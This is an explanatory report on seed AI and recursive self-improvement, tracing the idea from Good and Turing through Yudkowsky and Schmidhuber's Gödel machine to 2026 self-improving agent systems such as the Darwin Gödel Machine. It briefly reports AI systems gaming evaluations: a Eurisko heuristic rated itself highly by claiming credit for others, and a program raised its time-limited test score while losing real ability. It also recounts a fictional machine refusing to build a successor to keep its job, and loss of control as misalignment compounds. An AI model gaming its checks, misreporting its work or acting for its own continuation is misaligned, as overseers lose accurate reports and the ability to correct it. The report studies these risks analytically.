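# Seed AI and Human-Like Thought: Would a Self-Improving AI Think Like Us, and Would It Need To?

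## The intelligence explosion and the idea of a seed AI

A seed AI is a hypothetical artificial intelligence that starts with modest abilities and makes itself smarter by redesigning its own workings. Each improvement makes it better at finding the next one. If this process continued and sped up, it could lead to superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in almost all domains of interest. The rapid rise is known as an intelligence explosion, and the takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence. As of December 2026, no AI improves itself this way without human direction, though several companies are working towards one that would.

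### Good's argument and Good's machine

The British statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the classic argument for expecting an explosion. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", and he needed only a few lines to get from there to his conclusion:

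1. An ultraintelligent machine is far better than any person at every intellectual task.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual task.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself.
4. Those machines would be better designers still, and so on, until human intelligence is far behind.

A machine that is better than people at design may still be unable to design a machine better than itself. The inference works if people designed the ultraintelligent machine, since a better designer should then be able to design a better one. It is weaker if people found it by luck. The "and so on" also assumes that the next improvement does not get harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding it. Good did not argue for this assumption, but wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

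A machine might also choose not to design a better one, even if it could. Good recalled a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses because it does not want to lose its job, and answered that such a machine could instead improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. This idea is close to what people later called a seed AI. In his best-known line, Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that the machine is "docile enough to tell us how ...".

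Most of the monograph is about the brain. Good thought that designing an ultraintelligent machine would require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both, and he started from the work of the psychologist Donald Hebb. In Hebb's theory, a cell assembly is a large group of neurons that reverberates as a unit for about half a second while damping down the rest of the cortex. A word or familiar phrase often has its own assembly. Good added subassemblies, smaller and more tightly connected groups that stay active for about ten seconds after the assembly has broken up. In his account, one idea calls up another because their assemblies share subassemblies, and the meaning of a statement lies in the subassemblies it leaves active.

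Good wanted to build this scheme in hardware. He assumed a very large artificial neural net with a vast number of parts working at once, perhaps linked by tiny radio transmitters, and an ordinary computer for the more formal operations. The machine would learn from positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does. It would need to be very good with language so that its instructor could teach it quickly and later learn from it. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine before 2000. He was wrong about the date, and today's systems don't use radio transmitters, but the leading AI systems of 2026 can fairly be described as large neural nets that handle language and learn partly by reinforcement.

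Good, who introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion, expected people to build the first ultraintelligent machine in their own image. He declined to speculate about the later machines, which other machines would design: "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Whether a self-improving AI would think like a person therefore depends a good deal on whether we mean the machine that starts the explosion or the machines that come out of it.

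### From the child machine to the seed AI

Good's wartime colleague Alan Turing had already suggested, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it, instead of programming an adult mind by hand. Turing hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so that the programming would be manageable. The teacher would use rewards and punishments, but also a symbolic language for giving orders, because rewards and punishments alone convey very little information.

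Turing did not expect anyone to get the child machine right at the first attempt. He pictured an experimenter who builds one, sees how well it learns, and then tries another. He compared this to evolution, with the structure of the child machine as the hereditary material and the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection. Under this scheme, the experimenter improves the design between one machine and the next, while the machine itself only learns. Turing also addressed an apparent paradox, that a learning machine changes its rules even though its rules of operation ought to describe it completely, whatever happens to it. He answered that the basic rules stay constant and learning alters only lesser rules of temporary validity, and he suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States.

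In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes a seed AI from Turing's child machine by whether it can improve its own architecture, meaning the parts of a cognitive system and the way they work together. A child machine adds learned knowledge to a more or less fixed architecture, while a seed AI improves the architecture itself. Bostrom says only that Turing "seems" to have had a fixed architecture in mind. This caution is warranted because Turing also wrote, in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), that a machine could help to write its own programs, predict the effect of changes to its own structure, and modify its programs to serve some purpose better. He thought these were possibilities of the near future.

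The term "seed AI" came half a century later, from the American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In a mailing-list message headed *Re: AI*, Yudkowsky (1999) said he had invented the term and defined a seed AI as one that understands its own source code and can rewrite that code and its architecture. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, then uses its new intelligence to redesign itself again. He expected this to continue until the AI reached the limits of its hardware or was intelligent enough to invent nanotechnology and build whatever it needed.

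Over the next three years Yudkowsky turned the definition into a research programme. In May 2000 he announced *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, a long document on how to build "a self-improving or 'seed' AI". In *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), he assumed that a seed AI would be the route to what he called the Singularity, the technological creation of a smarter-than-human intelligence. *Milestones for GISAI* (2001) sets out his modest first steps, which were to get the parts of the system working in isolation and then to have them produce together a single "choreographed" thought, every step of which the programmers had worked out in advance. In a February 2002 message, he guessed that 80% of the effort of building a seed AI would go into general intelligence, 10% into making that intelligence self-improving, and 10% into making it "Friendly", his word for benevolent.

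Yudkowsky had in mind a hand-built general intelligence with self-improvement as a fairly small addition, not the small kernel of self-rewriting code, from which intelligence would grow, that the name suggests. He did not expect it to be a copy of a person. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), which lays out his design, ends with a part on how AIs would probably differ from humans and the advantages this could give them, above all in improving themselves.

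Bostrom's book brought the term to a much wider readership. Bostrom says a seed AI could begin by relying on trial and error or help from its programmers, and only later understand its own workings well enough to engineer new algorithms. It might reach that point through general intelligence, or by crossing some threshold in an especially relevant field such as computer science. Attempts to build general AI might therefore fail almost completely until someone adds the last missing part, after which progress could be very fast. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a 2014 online study guide to the book, defines a seed AI more simply as a modest AI that can bootstrap itself into an impressive one by improving its own architecture.

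### Three uses of similar words

Seed AI is a design approach that aims to build a system that can understand and modify itself. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which each improvement makes the improver better at finding further improvements. People often use the terms interchangeably, but the process can happen without a seed AI. A company whose AI models help build better models, which then help build even better ones, has at least the beginnings of recursive self-improvement, even if no model ever modifies its own code. Conversely, a seed AI might stop improving after two rounds.

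The AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel add to the confusion by using the phrase "seed AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for an AI of about human level that can do AI research. Such an AI would not need a special self-modifying design. It could work like a good human engineer, reading papers and running experiments. Their arguments about a seed AGI therefore do not automatically apply to a seed AI in Yudkowsky's sense.

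### Language models and emulated brains

Two kinds of system, one real and one hypothetical, come up constantly in the debate over whether a self-improving AI would resemble us.

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable values called weights. Training begins with text, most of it written by people. The network repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a passage, and after each prediction an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right fragment a little more likely. Predicting well requires knowledge about the world, much of which the network picks up during training. Developers then train the model further on tasks, rewarding answers that people prefer or code that passes its tests. With the right tools, an LLM can also write, run and fix programs over many hours, and an LLM working this way is called an agent. Anthropic's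 Claude and OpenAI's GPT models are LLMs. Ordinary use doesn't change their weights. LLMs don't fit neatly with the idea of an AI that understands its own source code, because the code that runs an LLM is comparatively short, and nearly everything it has learned is stored in weights that nobody wrote and that researchers can only partly interpret.

Whole brain emulation would be a computer simulation of a particular human brain, detailed enough to reproduce its thinking. One would scan a preserved brain in thin slices, have software reconstruct the network of neurons from the images, add models of how each type of neuron behaves, and run the result on a powerful enough computer. Nobody would need to understand how thought works, only how the brain's basic components work. The practical obstacles are large. Researchers have had the wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302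 neurons, since the 1980s, but a wiring diagram does not show how strong the connections are or which ones excite and which inhibit. Experts have disagreed sharply on whether the approach matters. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* cites a survey by Bostrom and Vincent Müller on which research approaches might contribute most to human-level AI. Whole brain emulation was picked by 46% of participants at conferences on artificial general intelligence, but by none of the respondents from the hundred most cited AI researchers. For the present question, emulation is useful mainly as a limiting case, because it would be a machine mind that is human by construction but is also software that someone could copy, speed up or edit.

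### Where the term stands in 2026

By 2026 "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) had become an industry slogan, and "seed AI" had mostly dropped out of use. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark use "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. They say that Anthropic has not reached that point and that it is not inevitable. As of May 2026, Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its codebase. It also runs experiments towards goals that people have set. People still choose which problems to work on, judge whether a result is believable, and decide when to abandon a line of research.

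Others use the term more loosely. *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes OpenAI as seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement" in current systems and reports that the Japanese company Sakana AI has opened an RSI Lab. A specialist interviewed by Der Spiegel (2026) objects that people still choose which part of the code the AI should improve, and that an AI that cannot judge its own results may stop after the first loop. Anthropic disputes part of this. Many of its staff consider Claude's code about as good as human code, and an automated Claude reviewer checks every proposed change. But code is easier to judge than a research direction, and Anthropic agrees that people are still better at judging research directions.

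Investors are already funding recursive self-improvement, although its definition is not settled. In May, Brandom's *What happens when AI starts building itself?* (2026) reported in TechCrunch that Recursive Superintelligence had publicly launched with $650 million to build a recursively self-improving model. Richard Socher runs the San Francisco start-up with Peter Norvig and other well-known researchers. In August, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that Lilian Weng had left Thinking Machines Lab, which she co-founded, to lead work on recursive self-improvement at OpenAI. The effort that sounds most like the seed AI of 1999 is at another start-up, Discovery Loop, which plans to use its automated research system first on its own AI architectures.

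Yudkowsky described an AI that rewrites its own workings. In the usual loop of 2026, a model instead writes code and runs experiments inside a company, the company trains a new model at great expense, and the new model takes over the work. The model doing the improving and the model being improved are separate systems, with people and a large amount of computing hardware in between. People still disagree about whether this difference is fundamental or will fade as humans direct less of the process.

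### The two claims

This report examines the claim that a seed AI could become superintelligent while thinking in ways that have little in common with human thought. Bostrom holds a stronger version of this claim, that most AIs are likely to be extremely alien in both their architecture and their goals. The report also examines the claim that a fast intelligence explosion, with a takeoff lasting from days to a year or two, needs human-like cognition. Some of the disagreement arises because people use "human-like" to refer to different things, from the algorithm a system runs to the motives it has.

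The claims are in tension, but both could be true if an alien AI could reach superintelligence, but only slowly. They could also both be true if the explosion began with a human-like machine and ended with something else, which is roughly what Good described in 1965.

People who worry about catastrophic risk care about the first claim because everyday ways of predicting and restraining others rely on shared motives. Bostrom sees no reason to expect love, hate or pride in an AI unless somebody deliberately puts them there, and a machine without them might not be docile in any sense that Good would have recognised. A human-like machine offers no guarantee either, given how people with great power have behaved. The claim about speed affects how much warning there would be. If a fast explosion needs human-like cognition, researchers know roughly what to look for, and an AI without it leaves more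 time to notice and correct mistakes. If it does not, a system that looks narrow and strange could improve quickly while everyone is watching for something that resembles a person. Anthropic warns that in the fully automated case, the occasional misalignment in today's models could compound as each model builds the next, until people lose control. The kind of mind people start with matters because they may not get to design much after that.

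## How a seed AI is meant to improve itself

Two of the most detailed accounts of a self-rewriting AI have little in common. In 2002 Yudkowsky proposed building a crude general intelligence, modelled loosely on the human mind, and letting it work on its own parts. He describes the mind at length but says much less about how it would recognise an improvement. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that rewrites its own code only when it has proved mathematically that the rewrite will be an improvement. He makes this rule exact but lets almost any program serve as the mind. Nobody has built either design as its author described it.

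### Five levels of a mind

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky describes intelligence as a "supersystem" of specialised parts that depend on one another. Without one of its main parts a mind stops working, much as a body does without a heart. He sorts the parts into five levels, each of which needs the one below it:

1. Code consists of the program text and data structures that programmers write. The human counterpart is neurons and their wiring.
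2. Sensory modalities are systems like sight and hearing. Layers of feature detectors pick out edges, textures and shapes from raw input. In his theory the same layers also run in reverse, as feature controllers, to produce mental images.
3. Concepts come from experience. A mind notices what several experiences share, stores it, and can then use it both to recognise things and to imagine them. Someone with the concept "red" can spot a red car and also picture red grass.
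4. Thoughts are temporary structures of concepts, typically sentences, that build or change a mental image.
5. Deliberation is a sequence of thoughts that explains, predicts, plans or designs something.

To show how much goes on below the level of thoughts, he asks readers to picture a triangular light bulb. He himself saw a glass pyramid with smoothed edges. His mind had turned a flat triangle into a solid and rounded off the sharp glass in under a second, without any conscious decision. He offers this as an illustration and says it is not evidence for the theory.

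Many AI programs of the time stored "light bulb" as a token whose meaning was supposed to come from its links to other tokens. Yudkowsky thought this left out whole levels of organization, and compared it to building a calculator without knowing how addition works. A team doing that might try to store the answer to every sum of two 32-bit numbers, about eighteen billion billion entries. An ordinary chip doesn't need the table because it computes each sum from the digits.

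The main parts of the design therefore come from human cognition. He expected deliberation, which people notice as their inner narrative, to be even more central in an AI than in a person. He treated the human mind as a source of ideas and evolution as "a dangerous template", so an AI could have different senses and handle memory differently. His seed AI would resemble a human mind in its overall architecture but differ in much of the detail. He expected it to end up further from us, for reasons covered in a later section.

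He did not think that neural networks could do the job on their own. He called them "generically" intelligent because, given enough computing power, they can be trained on any problem where small changes bring gradual progress, but he denied that they were generally intelligent. He wrote that those who boasted that neural networks shared the brain's parallel architecture should have claimed an earthworm's brain at most. He did want his AI to share their tolerance of small changes, which usually make a neural network slightly worse but make ordinary code crash.

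This judgement now looks wrong, because today's large language models acquired a very wide range of abilities without anybody programming concepts and thoughts as separate levels. They may have formed something similar internally, but if so, nobody designed it. This matters for self-improvement because Yudkowsky's plan relies on parts that the programmers, and later the AI, can understand.

### A sense for code

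People have no sensory modality for program code. Yudkowsky compares a human programmer to a blind painter who lacks even a visual cortex and has to work one pixel at a time. He proposes giving the AI such a modality, a "codic cortex". It is the hardest of three modalities he suggests for an early AI, after one for colliding billiard balls and one for a Go board of 100 by 100 points.

Yudkowsky uses an example from Roger Shepard about colour vision to explain what it would mean to perceive code. The way natural surfaces reflect light varies along roughly five to seven dimensions, so the human eye, with three colour channels, cannot tell all surfaces apart. But natural light varies along only three dimensions, so three channels are just enough to correct for changes in lighting, and a surface looks the same colour in sun and shade. Yudkowsky concludes that a sense should pick out what stays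 the same when conditions change.

The equivalent for code is seeing that two different programs do the same thing in the same basic way. In the Fibonacci sequence, each number is the sum of the two before it. One program can compute the sequence by calling itself and another by running a loop, and their instructions may have nothing in common byte for byte. An AI with a good codic sense would see one algorithm in two "orientations", as a person sees the same chess pawn when it is tipped to one side. He did not expect this sense to work on every possible program. Human vision works on ordinary scenes but would be useless on random pixels, and he thought a code sense without similar limits would probably extract the wrong information.

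With a codic sense, an AI might program better than people, and so start improving itself, while its general intelligence was still fairly primitive. The Fibonacci example shows what such a sense should achieve, but not how to build one. Yudkowsky called the task very challenging because human programming languages are so fragile.

### How an improvement feeds back

A young seed AI would understand only small pieces of itself. Yudkowsky expected the programmers to have it start by improving simple components, with a clear measure of success for each. It could also learn by watching itself. For example, if it notices that giving one of its processes more computing power tends to produce useful ideas on a certain kind of problem, it can do so deliberately whenever that kind of problem comes up.

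Once the AI has improved a component, that component is partly the AI's own product. Yudkowsky calls this self-encapsulation. Suppose an AI rewrites the routine that retrieves its memories. Better recall makes it a better programmer, so it may be able to improve the routine again. Improvements that people make elsewhere in the system can have the same effect by making the AI more capable. But a second round of improvement does not guarantee a third. If the AI has reworked only a few small components, these further gains will be small compared with what the programmers achieve directly.

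For the same reason, he wanted the AI to form its own concepts wherever possible. "What the AI creates, the AI can use and improve," he wrote. An AI may be unable to modify knowledge that a programmer wrote in by hand, and it may lack the related things it would have learned by acquiring that knowledge itself.

He distinguishes two kinds of self-improving process. In weak self-improvement, a roughly constant improver works on a growing body of content. His main example is human culture, which has grown faster and faster because knowledge makes it easier to acquire more knowledge, while the brains doing the work have hardly changed in fifty thousand years. In strong self-improvement, the content also improves the improver. A seed AI that discovers a better way to reason uses it to look for the next discovery, whereas no human brain has been able to improve itself so directly.

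AI companies in 2026 fall somewhere in between, since their models keep improving while the researchers who direct them have the same brains.

Yudkowsky did not conclude that strong self-improvement must be faster than anything in human history. A seed AI starts with a very weak improver, so its progress might be slower than exponential at first and faster than exponential later. The history of culture cannot settle the question because culture began with an improver that was already powerful.

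He also did not see self-improvement as a way around the hard part of AI. Seed AI brings benefits only once there is some intelligence to put to use, so recursive self-improvement is "not a cheap way to achieve AI", which is why most of his paper is about how minds work. Near the end he acknowledged that an unintelligent process could in theory produce general intelligence, since evolution did, although it took a very long time. Building general intelligence first was his best guess at a strategy, and he had no proof that starting with self-improvement was impossible.

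### From optimising compiler to open-ended self-improvement

Yudkowsky divides the development of a seed AI into stages he calls epochs. He uses separate scales for how well the AI understands code, how it finds improvements, and how much of the work it does. The table shows these scales side by side, although an AI could be further along on one than on another.

| Stage | Understanding of code | Supply of improvements | Share of the work |
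|---|---|---|---|
| First | The AI tidies code without changing the algorithm | It applies a fixed set of routines until they run out | It helps no more than an ordinary compiler does |
| Second | It changes algorithms to suit simple beliefs about their purpose | It can search for more, but each further gain costs far more computing | It improves a handful of components, and programmers do nearly everything |
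| Third | It connects measures of usefulness to particular algorithms, and can invent and test new ones | It always has many possible improvements in view, but only programmers open up new kinds | It does a significant part of the work, and programmers supply the creativity |
| Fourth | It understands how its code produces intelligence and can add a new process that contributes | Its own improvements sometimes make it smart enough to see new kinds | It makes the same sort of improvements as the programmers, who are still better at it |

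An optimising compiler, which translates code into machine instructions and makes the result run faster without changing what it does, cannot get past the first stage. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) describes what would probably happen if a compiler like this ran on its own code. The first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and after a few more passes there would be nothing left to gain, because a faster compiler still has only the same set of optimisations to apply.

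At the second stage, an AI would understand what two versions of a stack have in common. A stack is a store that returns the newest item first, and programmers can build it in several ways. In 2002, Yudkowsky thought no existing AI could work out this similarity for itself. A leading language model today could easily explain it. Claude seems closest to the third stage, judging by its share of the work at Anthropic, but its understanding of itself is less advanced because nobody, including Claude, can fully interpret its weights.

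A further scale for overall intelligence runs from tools, through prehuman AI with some mind-like behaviour, to "infrahuman" AI, which has the same basic character as human intelligence but is substantially inferior overall. He suggests testing for this last level by whether people who talk to the AI recognise a mind on the other end. An AI that could never learn to communicate with or model other minds would fail, however well it programmed.

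Yudkowsky's lists stop there on purpose, because AI researchers in 2002 treated anything beyond as close to taboo. The obvious next steps are an AI that contributes as much as its programmers, then one that contributes more. Open-ended self-improvement comes after these, when progress no longer needs programmers. By the time the AI has made every improvement it can see, it has become smart enough to see others. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had any idea where this point lies or how fast the AI would improve after it.

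### The domino question

Whether an AI reaches that point depends on how improvements trigger one another. Yudkowsky compares them to dominoes. Pushing one over may topple no others, a few neighbours, or the entire row, and the outcome depends much more on how the dominoes are arranged than on the first push. He gives no formula, but a simple illustrative model, not his own, shows why this matters.

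Suppose that each improvement triggers, on average, k further improvements of the same size. The original counts as 1. It triggers k more, which trigger k² more, and so on. As long as k is below 1, the total is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

If k is 0.5, the total is 2, so the knock-on effects double the original gain. If k is 0.9, the total is 10, and at 0.99 it is 100. If k is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. At exactly 1, every round adds as much as the one before, so the total after 50 rounds is 50. At 1.1, it is more than 1,160.

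The same percentage increase in k can therefore have a small or very large effect. A 10% increase from 0.5 to 0.55 raises the total from 2 to about 2.2, while a 10% increase from 0.9 to 0.99 raises it from 10 to 100. Researchers who had only seen systems with a low k could easily be surprised. People often make the same point with a nuclear chain reaction, which grows exponentially if each neutron leads to more than one other on average. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* traces this comparison to Yudkowsky's 2008 writing.

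The model assumes that k stays constant, with no good reason. In Yampolskiy's compiler example, the second gain is only 0.15 times the first, and the ratio then falls to zero. Improvements usually get harder to find as the easy ones run out, which lowers k, but a more intelligent AI is better at finding them, which raises it. The model also leaves out time. An AI with k above 1 would improve without limit, but if each round took ten years, the improvement would be too slow to call an explosion. The equations that include time come later, with the question of speed.

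Yudkowsky argued that an AI's chain of self-improvements would not stop at the human level. Humans are the first species clever enough to develop science, and there is no sign that evolution had reached a ceiling when it produced us. It would be a strange coincidence if the limit on all possible minds lay exactly where we are. This is a good argument against improvement stopping exactly at the human level, but it gives no reason to think that each improvement would keep triggering others. The improvements could just as well run out somewhere below the human level or a little above it.

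### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber approached self-improvement through formal logic. He named his machine after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how a system of arithmetic can contain statements about itself. A Gödel machine starts with two programs that run side by side. One is a problem solver, which deals with the outside world and need not be very good. The other is a proof searcher. The machine also starts with a set of axioms that describe

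- its hardware, and what each operation costs
- whatever its designers know about the environment, including probabilities
- its own initial software
- its goal, in the form of a utility function

together with the usual rules of logic, arithmetic and probability.

A typical utility function is the total reward that the machine can expect from the present moment t until the end of its life at T, or E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)]. Time matters here, because a machine that spends its whole life on proofs never gets round to earning any reward. The machine improves itself as follows:

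1. The searcher writes a program that would change some or all of the machine's software.
2. It looks for a proof that running this program now has higher expected utility than leaving the software as it is.
3. If it finds a proof in time, the machine runs the program. The change can affect any part of the software, including the proof searcher.
4. If it finds none, the old software carries on and the search continues.

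"Leaving the software as it is" includes continuing the search, which might find a better change later. A proof that the change beats leaving the software as it is therefore also shows that it beats waiting for a better one. Schmidhuber calls such a change globally optimal. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because it depends on the axioms, goal and search method that the designers supplied, and the resulting program need not be the best one possible.

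The proof must also account for what the new software will do later, including any further changes it makes to itself. The machine can replace its goal only if the new goal is better by the standard of the old one. Yampolskiy asks whether some parts of a self-improving system, such as its goals or the module that checks its changes, must stay fixed forever, but no part of a Gödel machine's software has to stay fixed.

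Some useful proofs might be easy. Schmidhuber imagines a machine with an empty fridge at 8 p.m., when the shops close at 8:30. It need not prove which route is best, only that leaving now is better than staying at home. A machine with a hundred-year lifetime might prove something more ambitious, such as that it should spend ten of those years building faster hardware. The machine's utility function defines what counts as an improvement, so an improvement need not make the machine more intelligent. If the greatest reward came from repeating one simple action as fast as possible, the machine might delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

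Nothing in this design corresponds to Yudkowsky's five levels. The machine needs no senses as he defines them, no concepts abstracted from experience, and no inner narrative. If it worked, it would be a clear example of self-improvement that doesn't start from human-like cognition. It also looks like what Yudkowsky had criticized a year earlier as "physics envy", the hope that one simple process will explain intelligence. When asked whether humans might be probabilistic Gödel machines, Schmidhuber answered, "We do not know. We think they better be." He added that people seem to handle uncertainty by rules quite different from those of standard logic and probability.

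### Why proof search is impractical

The machine finds proofs by trying out short programs that write them. It gives each program running time in proportion to a probability assigned in advance, which is lower for longer programs. If the language has K instructions and the right program is n instructions long, the search can take about Kⁿ times as long as running that program alone. Schmidhuber shows that the search is optimal in one technical sense, because this factor does not grow as the problems get harder. But with only 10 instructions and a program 30 instructions long, the factor is 10³⁰. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second would need more than 30,000 years, even if the program itself finished in a single step.

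Schmidhuber answers that the machine could escape the delay by rewriting its own proof searcher. It could, but it would have to find the proof for that first rewrite with the slow searcher. He leaves open the practical question of which useful theorems to give the machine at the start so that it does not have to prove them from scratch. Yampolskiy classes the method as brute force, sure to find a better program if one exists but infeasible in practice.

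The second difficulty is that most changes to an AI are hard to prove useful, even with more computing power. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of an AI programmer that gets an extra tool for testing code. The tool may work well in one set-up but confuse the AI in another, depending on how developers trained the AI. Proving that the tool helps would require axioms that describe how a large neural network will behave on future tasks, and nobody has them. Schmidhuber points out that the axioms can include probabilities, which lets the machine state claims about an uncertain world, but this does not establish which of those claims are true.

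Zhang and colleagues test each change on programming tasks instead of requiring a formal proof, and the next section describes the results. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) also give up formal proof in *Statistical Gödel Machines*. They accept a change only when the statistical evidence is strong enough to keep the risk of mistakes within a set limit.

There are also improvements that no Gödel machine could accept, however fast it ran. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic cannot prove some true statements, and the machine has to ignore a change if no proof of its usefulness exists. Schmidhuber replies that people could not do much with such a change either. This is only partly right, because engineers regularly adopt changes because they pass tests, without proof.

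In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) make the limit more precise. They prove that any self-improver that requires proof that a change is an improvement, including the Gödel machine, misses infinitely many real improvements. A new program may be better because it gives an answer where the old one runs forever, and no sound proof system can confirm every case in which a program never stops.

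They also prove that no automatic check can always reach a decision while accepting every real improvement and nothing else. For any check that always reaches a decision, there is a program that runs the check on itself, then performs badly if accepted and well if rejected. The result does not apply to a procedure that consults a person, and it does not rule out checks that are useful most of the time.

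A different obstacle arises when each AI must prove that its successor will achieve the goal. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) calls this the Löbian obstacle and explains that a chain of such AIs has to use weaker and weaker logical theories. It treats the Gödel machine separately because that machine compares the expected utility of different actions.

Testing with a time limit avoids the problem of the contrary program, because a program that has to run the entire check first will run out of time. But the AI may then improve its test score while getting worse at the job. Moser and colleagues give an example with ten tasks. The original program can solve all ten but exceeds the time limit on every one, so it scores 0. Each update makes the program fast on one task and unable to solve another. After five updates, all of which passed the test, the program scores 5 but can solve only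 half the tasks it could solve at the start. They recommend occasionally repeating the tests with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss.

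## Self-improving programs built so far

Programs that rewrite parts of themselves go back more than forty years, and since 2025 a few have produced results that companies use. In a system built on a large language model, an improvement can change any of three levels:

1. The tools and prompts around the model, which are ordinary code and text. They determine what it sees, which files it can edit and what happens to its answers.
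2. The model's weights.
3. Its architecture, and the learning algorithm that turns experience into new weights.

Programs have found improvements at all three levels, but the clearest cases of an improved program designing its own next improvement involve only tools and prompts.

### Eurisko

The American computer scientist Douglas Lenat built Eurisko around 1980. It used heuristics (rules of thumb such as "look at extreme cases") and stored them in the same format as the things it was investigating, so heuristics could modify other heuristics. Eurisko kept the ones that seemed to lead to good results. Lenat chose the subjects and regularly went through the output by hand.

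In 1981 Douglas Lenat used Eurisko to design a fleet for a national tournament of the space-war game Traveller, in which every player had the same budget. Its fleet of many slow, heavily armed ships looked absurd to the other players but won the tournament. Another Eurisko fleet won in 1982 under changed rules.

Eurisko's share of the credit for this is disputed. Lenat put it at about 40%, with the other 60% his own. He also reported that one heuristic had earned a high rating by listing itself as a creator of other, successful heuristics. In 1984 Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna argued that Lenat's published account of AM, Eurisko's predecessor, did not match what the program did. Lenat did not release Eurisko's code at the time, so nobody else could rerun it. He came to believe that such programs stall because they contain too little knowledge about the world, and moved on to Cyc, a project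 to write down common-sense knowledge.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Language models supply much of the knowledge that Eurisko lacked. In 2025 Zhang and colleagues started the Darwin Gödel Machine with a single coding agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. Each round goes as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours agents that score well and have few offspring, but it can pick any of them.
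2. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes this feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The child attempts a set of programming tasks. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The run's best agent on SWE-bench was about as good as the best open-source agent designed by people, but worse than the best closed ones. The run took about two weeks.

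The system could change any of the agent's own Python code, but not the language model's weights, the tests, or the rules for picking parents and keeping the archive. One of its best inventions was a more precise editing tool. The original tool could only show or overwrite a whole file, while later agents could view selected lines and replace a particular piece of text. Another invention was to make several attempts at a task and have a language model choose the best one.

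Two comparison runs show that the gains depended on both self-improvement and the archive of earlier versions. In the first, the original agent made all the changes, so the agent making the changes never got better. The agents it produced improved at first, but the gains soon tapered off. In the second, the system kept no archive and always built on the latest version, so one bad change made all later progress harder. Two ancestors of the final SWE-bench agent scored worse than their own parents, and a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

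The new tools also helped language models that were not used in the run. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved agent solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, up from 19% for the original agent, but with OpenAI's o3-mini the rise was only from 23% to 33%. The size of the improvement therefore depended on the language model, which the system could not change.

### Making the improver editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the fact that rewriting an agent is a programming task, so an agent that gets better at the programming test should also get better at rewriting itself. Getting better at writing poetry would not help in this way. People wrote the step that turns test logs into instructions for the next change, and the system could not edit that step.

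*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed this restriction. A hyperagent is a single program in which one part does the task and another modifies the whole program, including itself. The table gives median scores over five runs on tasks the agents had not trained on.

| Task | Starting agent | Hyperagent with a fixed improver | Original Darwin Gödel Machine | Darwin Gödel Machine adapted by hand | Full hyperagent |
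|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting whether a conference accepted a paper | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.590 | 0.710 |
| Writing reward functions to train a simulated robot | 0.060 | 0.213 | 0.0 | 0.348 | 0.372 |

The full hyperagent clearly beat the version with a fixed improver. Its lead over the version that people had adapted by hand is not statistically significant, which suggests only that it did as well without the human adaptation. On programming it did about as well as the original system. The starting agent's score of zero on paper review is also misleading, because the agent failed by not giving its answers in the required format, and part of the later improvement came from learning to do so.

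Without being told to, hyperagents built a lasting memory and a way to track their performance across generations. In the robot task, they learned to write rewards that made the robot jump, while the hand-adapted system often got stuck on rewards that made it stand tall.

Other successors changed the search. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by how well its descendants perform, because a mediocre agent may have excellent descendants. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the machine's developers proved that, under reasonable assumptions, perfect knowledge of this measure would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. In practice, the system can only estimate it from the descendants produced so far. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) also describes Live-SWE-Agent, which builds and revises its own tools while working on a problem. All of these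 systems still work on the code around a model.

### AlphaEvolve

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's system of the same name for improving algorithms. The system's most relevant result here is that it sped up the training of the Gemini models it runs on. A person supplies a program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores the result. Gemini models are given earlier versions with their scores and propose edits. The system runs and scores each new version and stores the promising ones for later prompts. It can also evolve the wording of its own prompts, but it can't change the Gemini models' weights or the scoring function.

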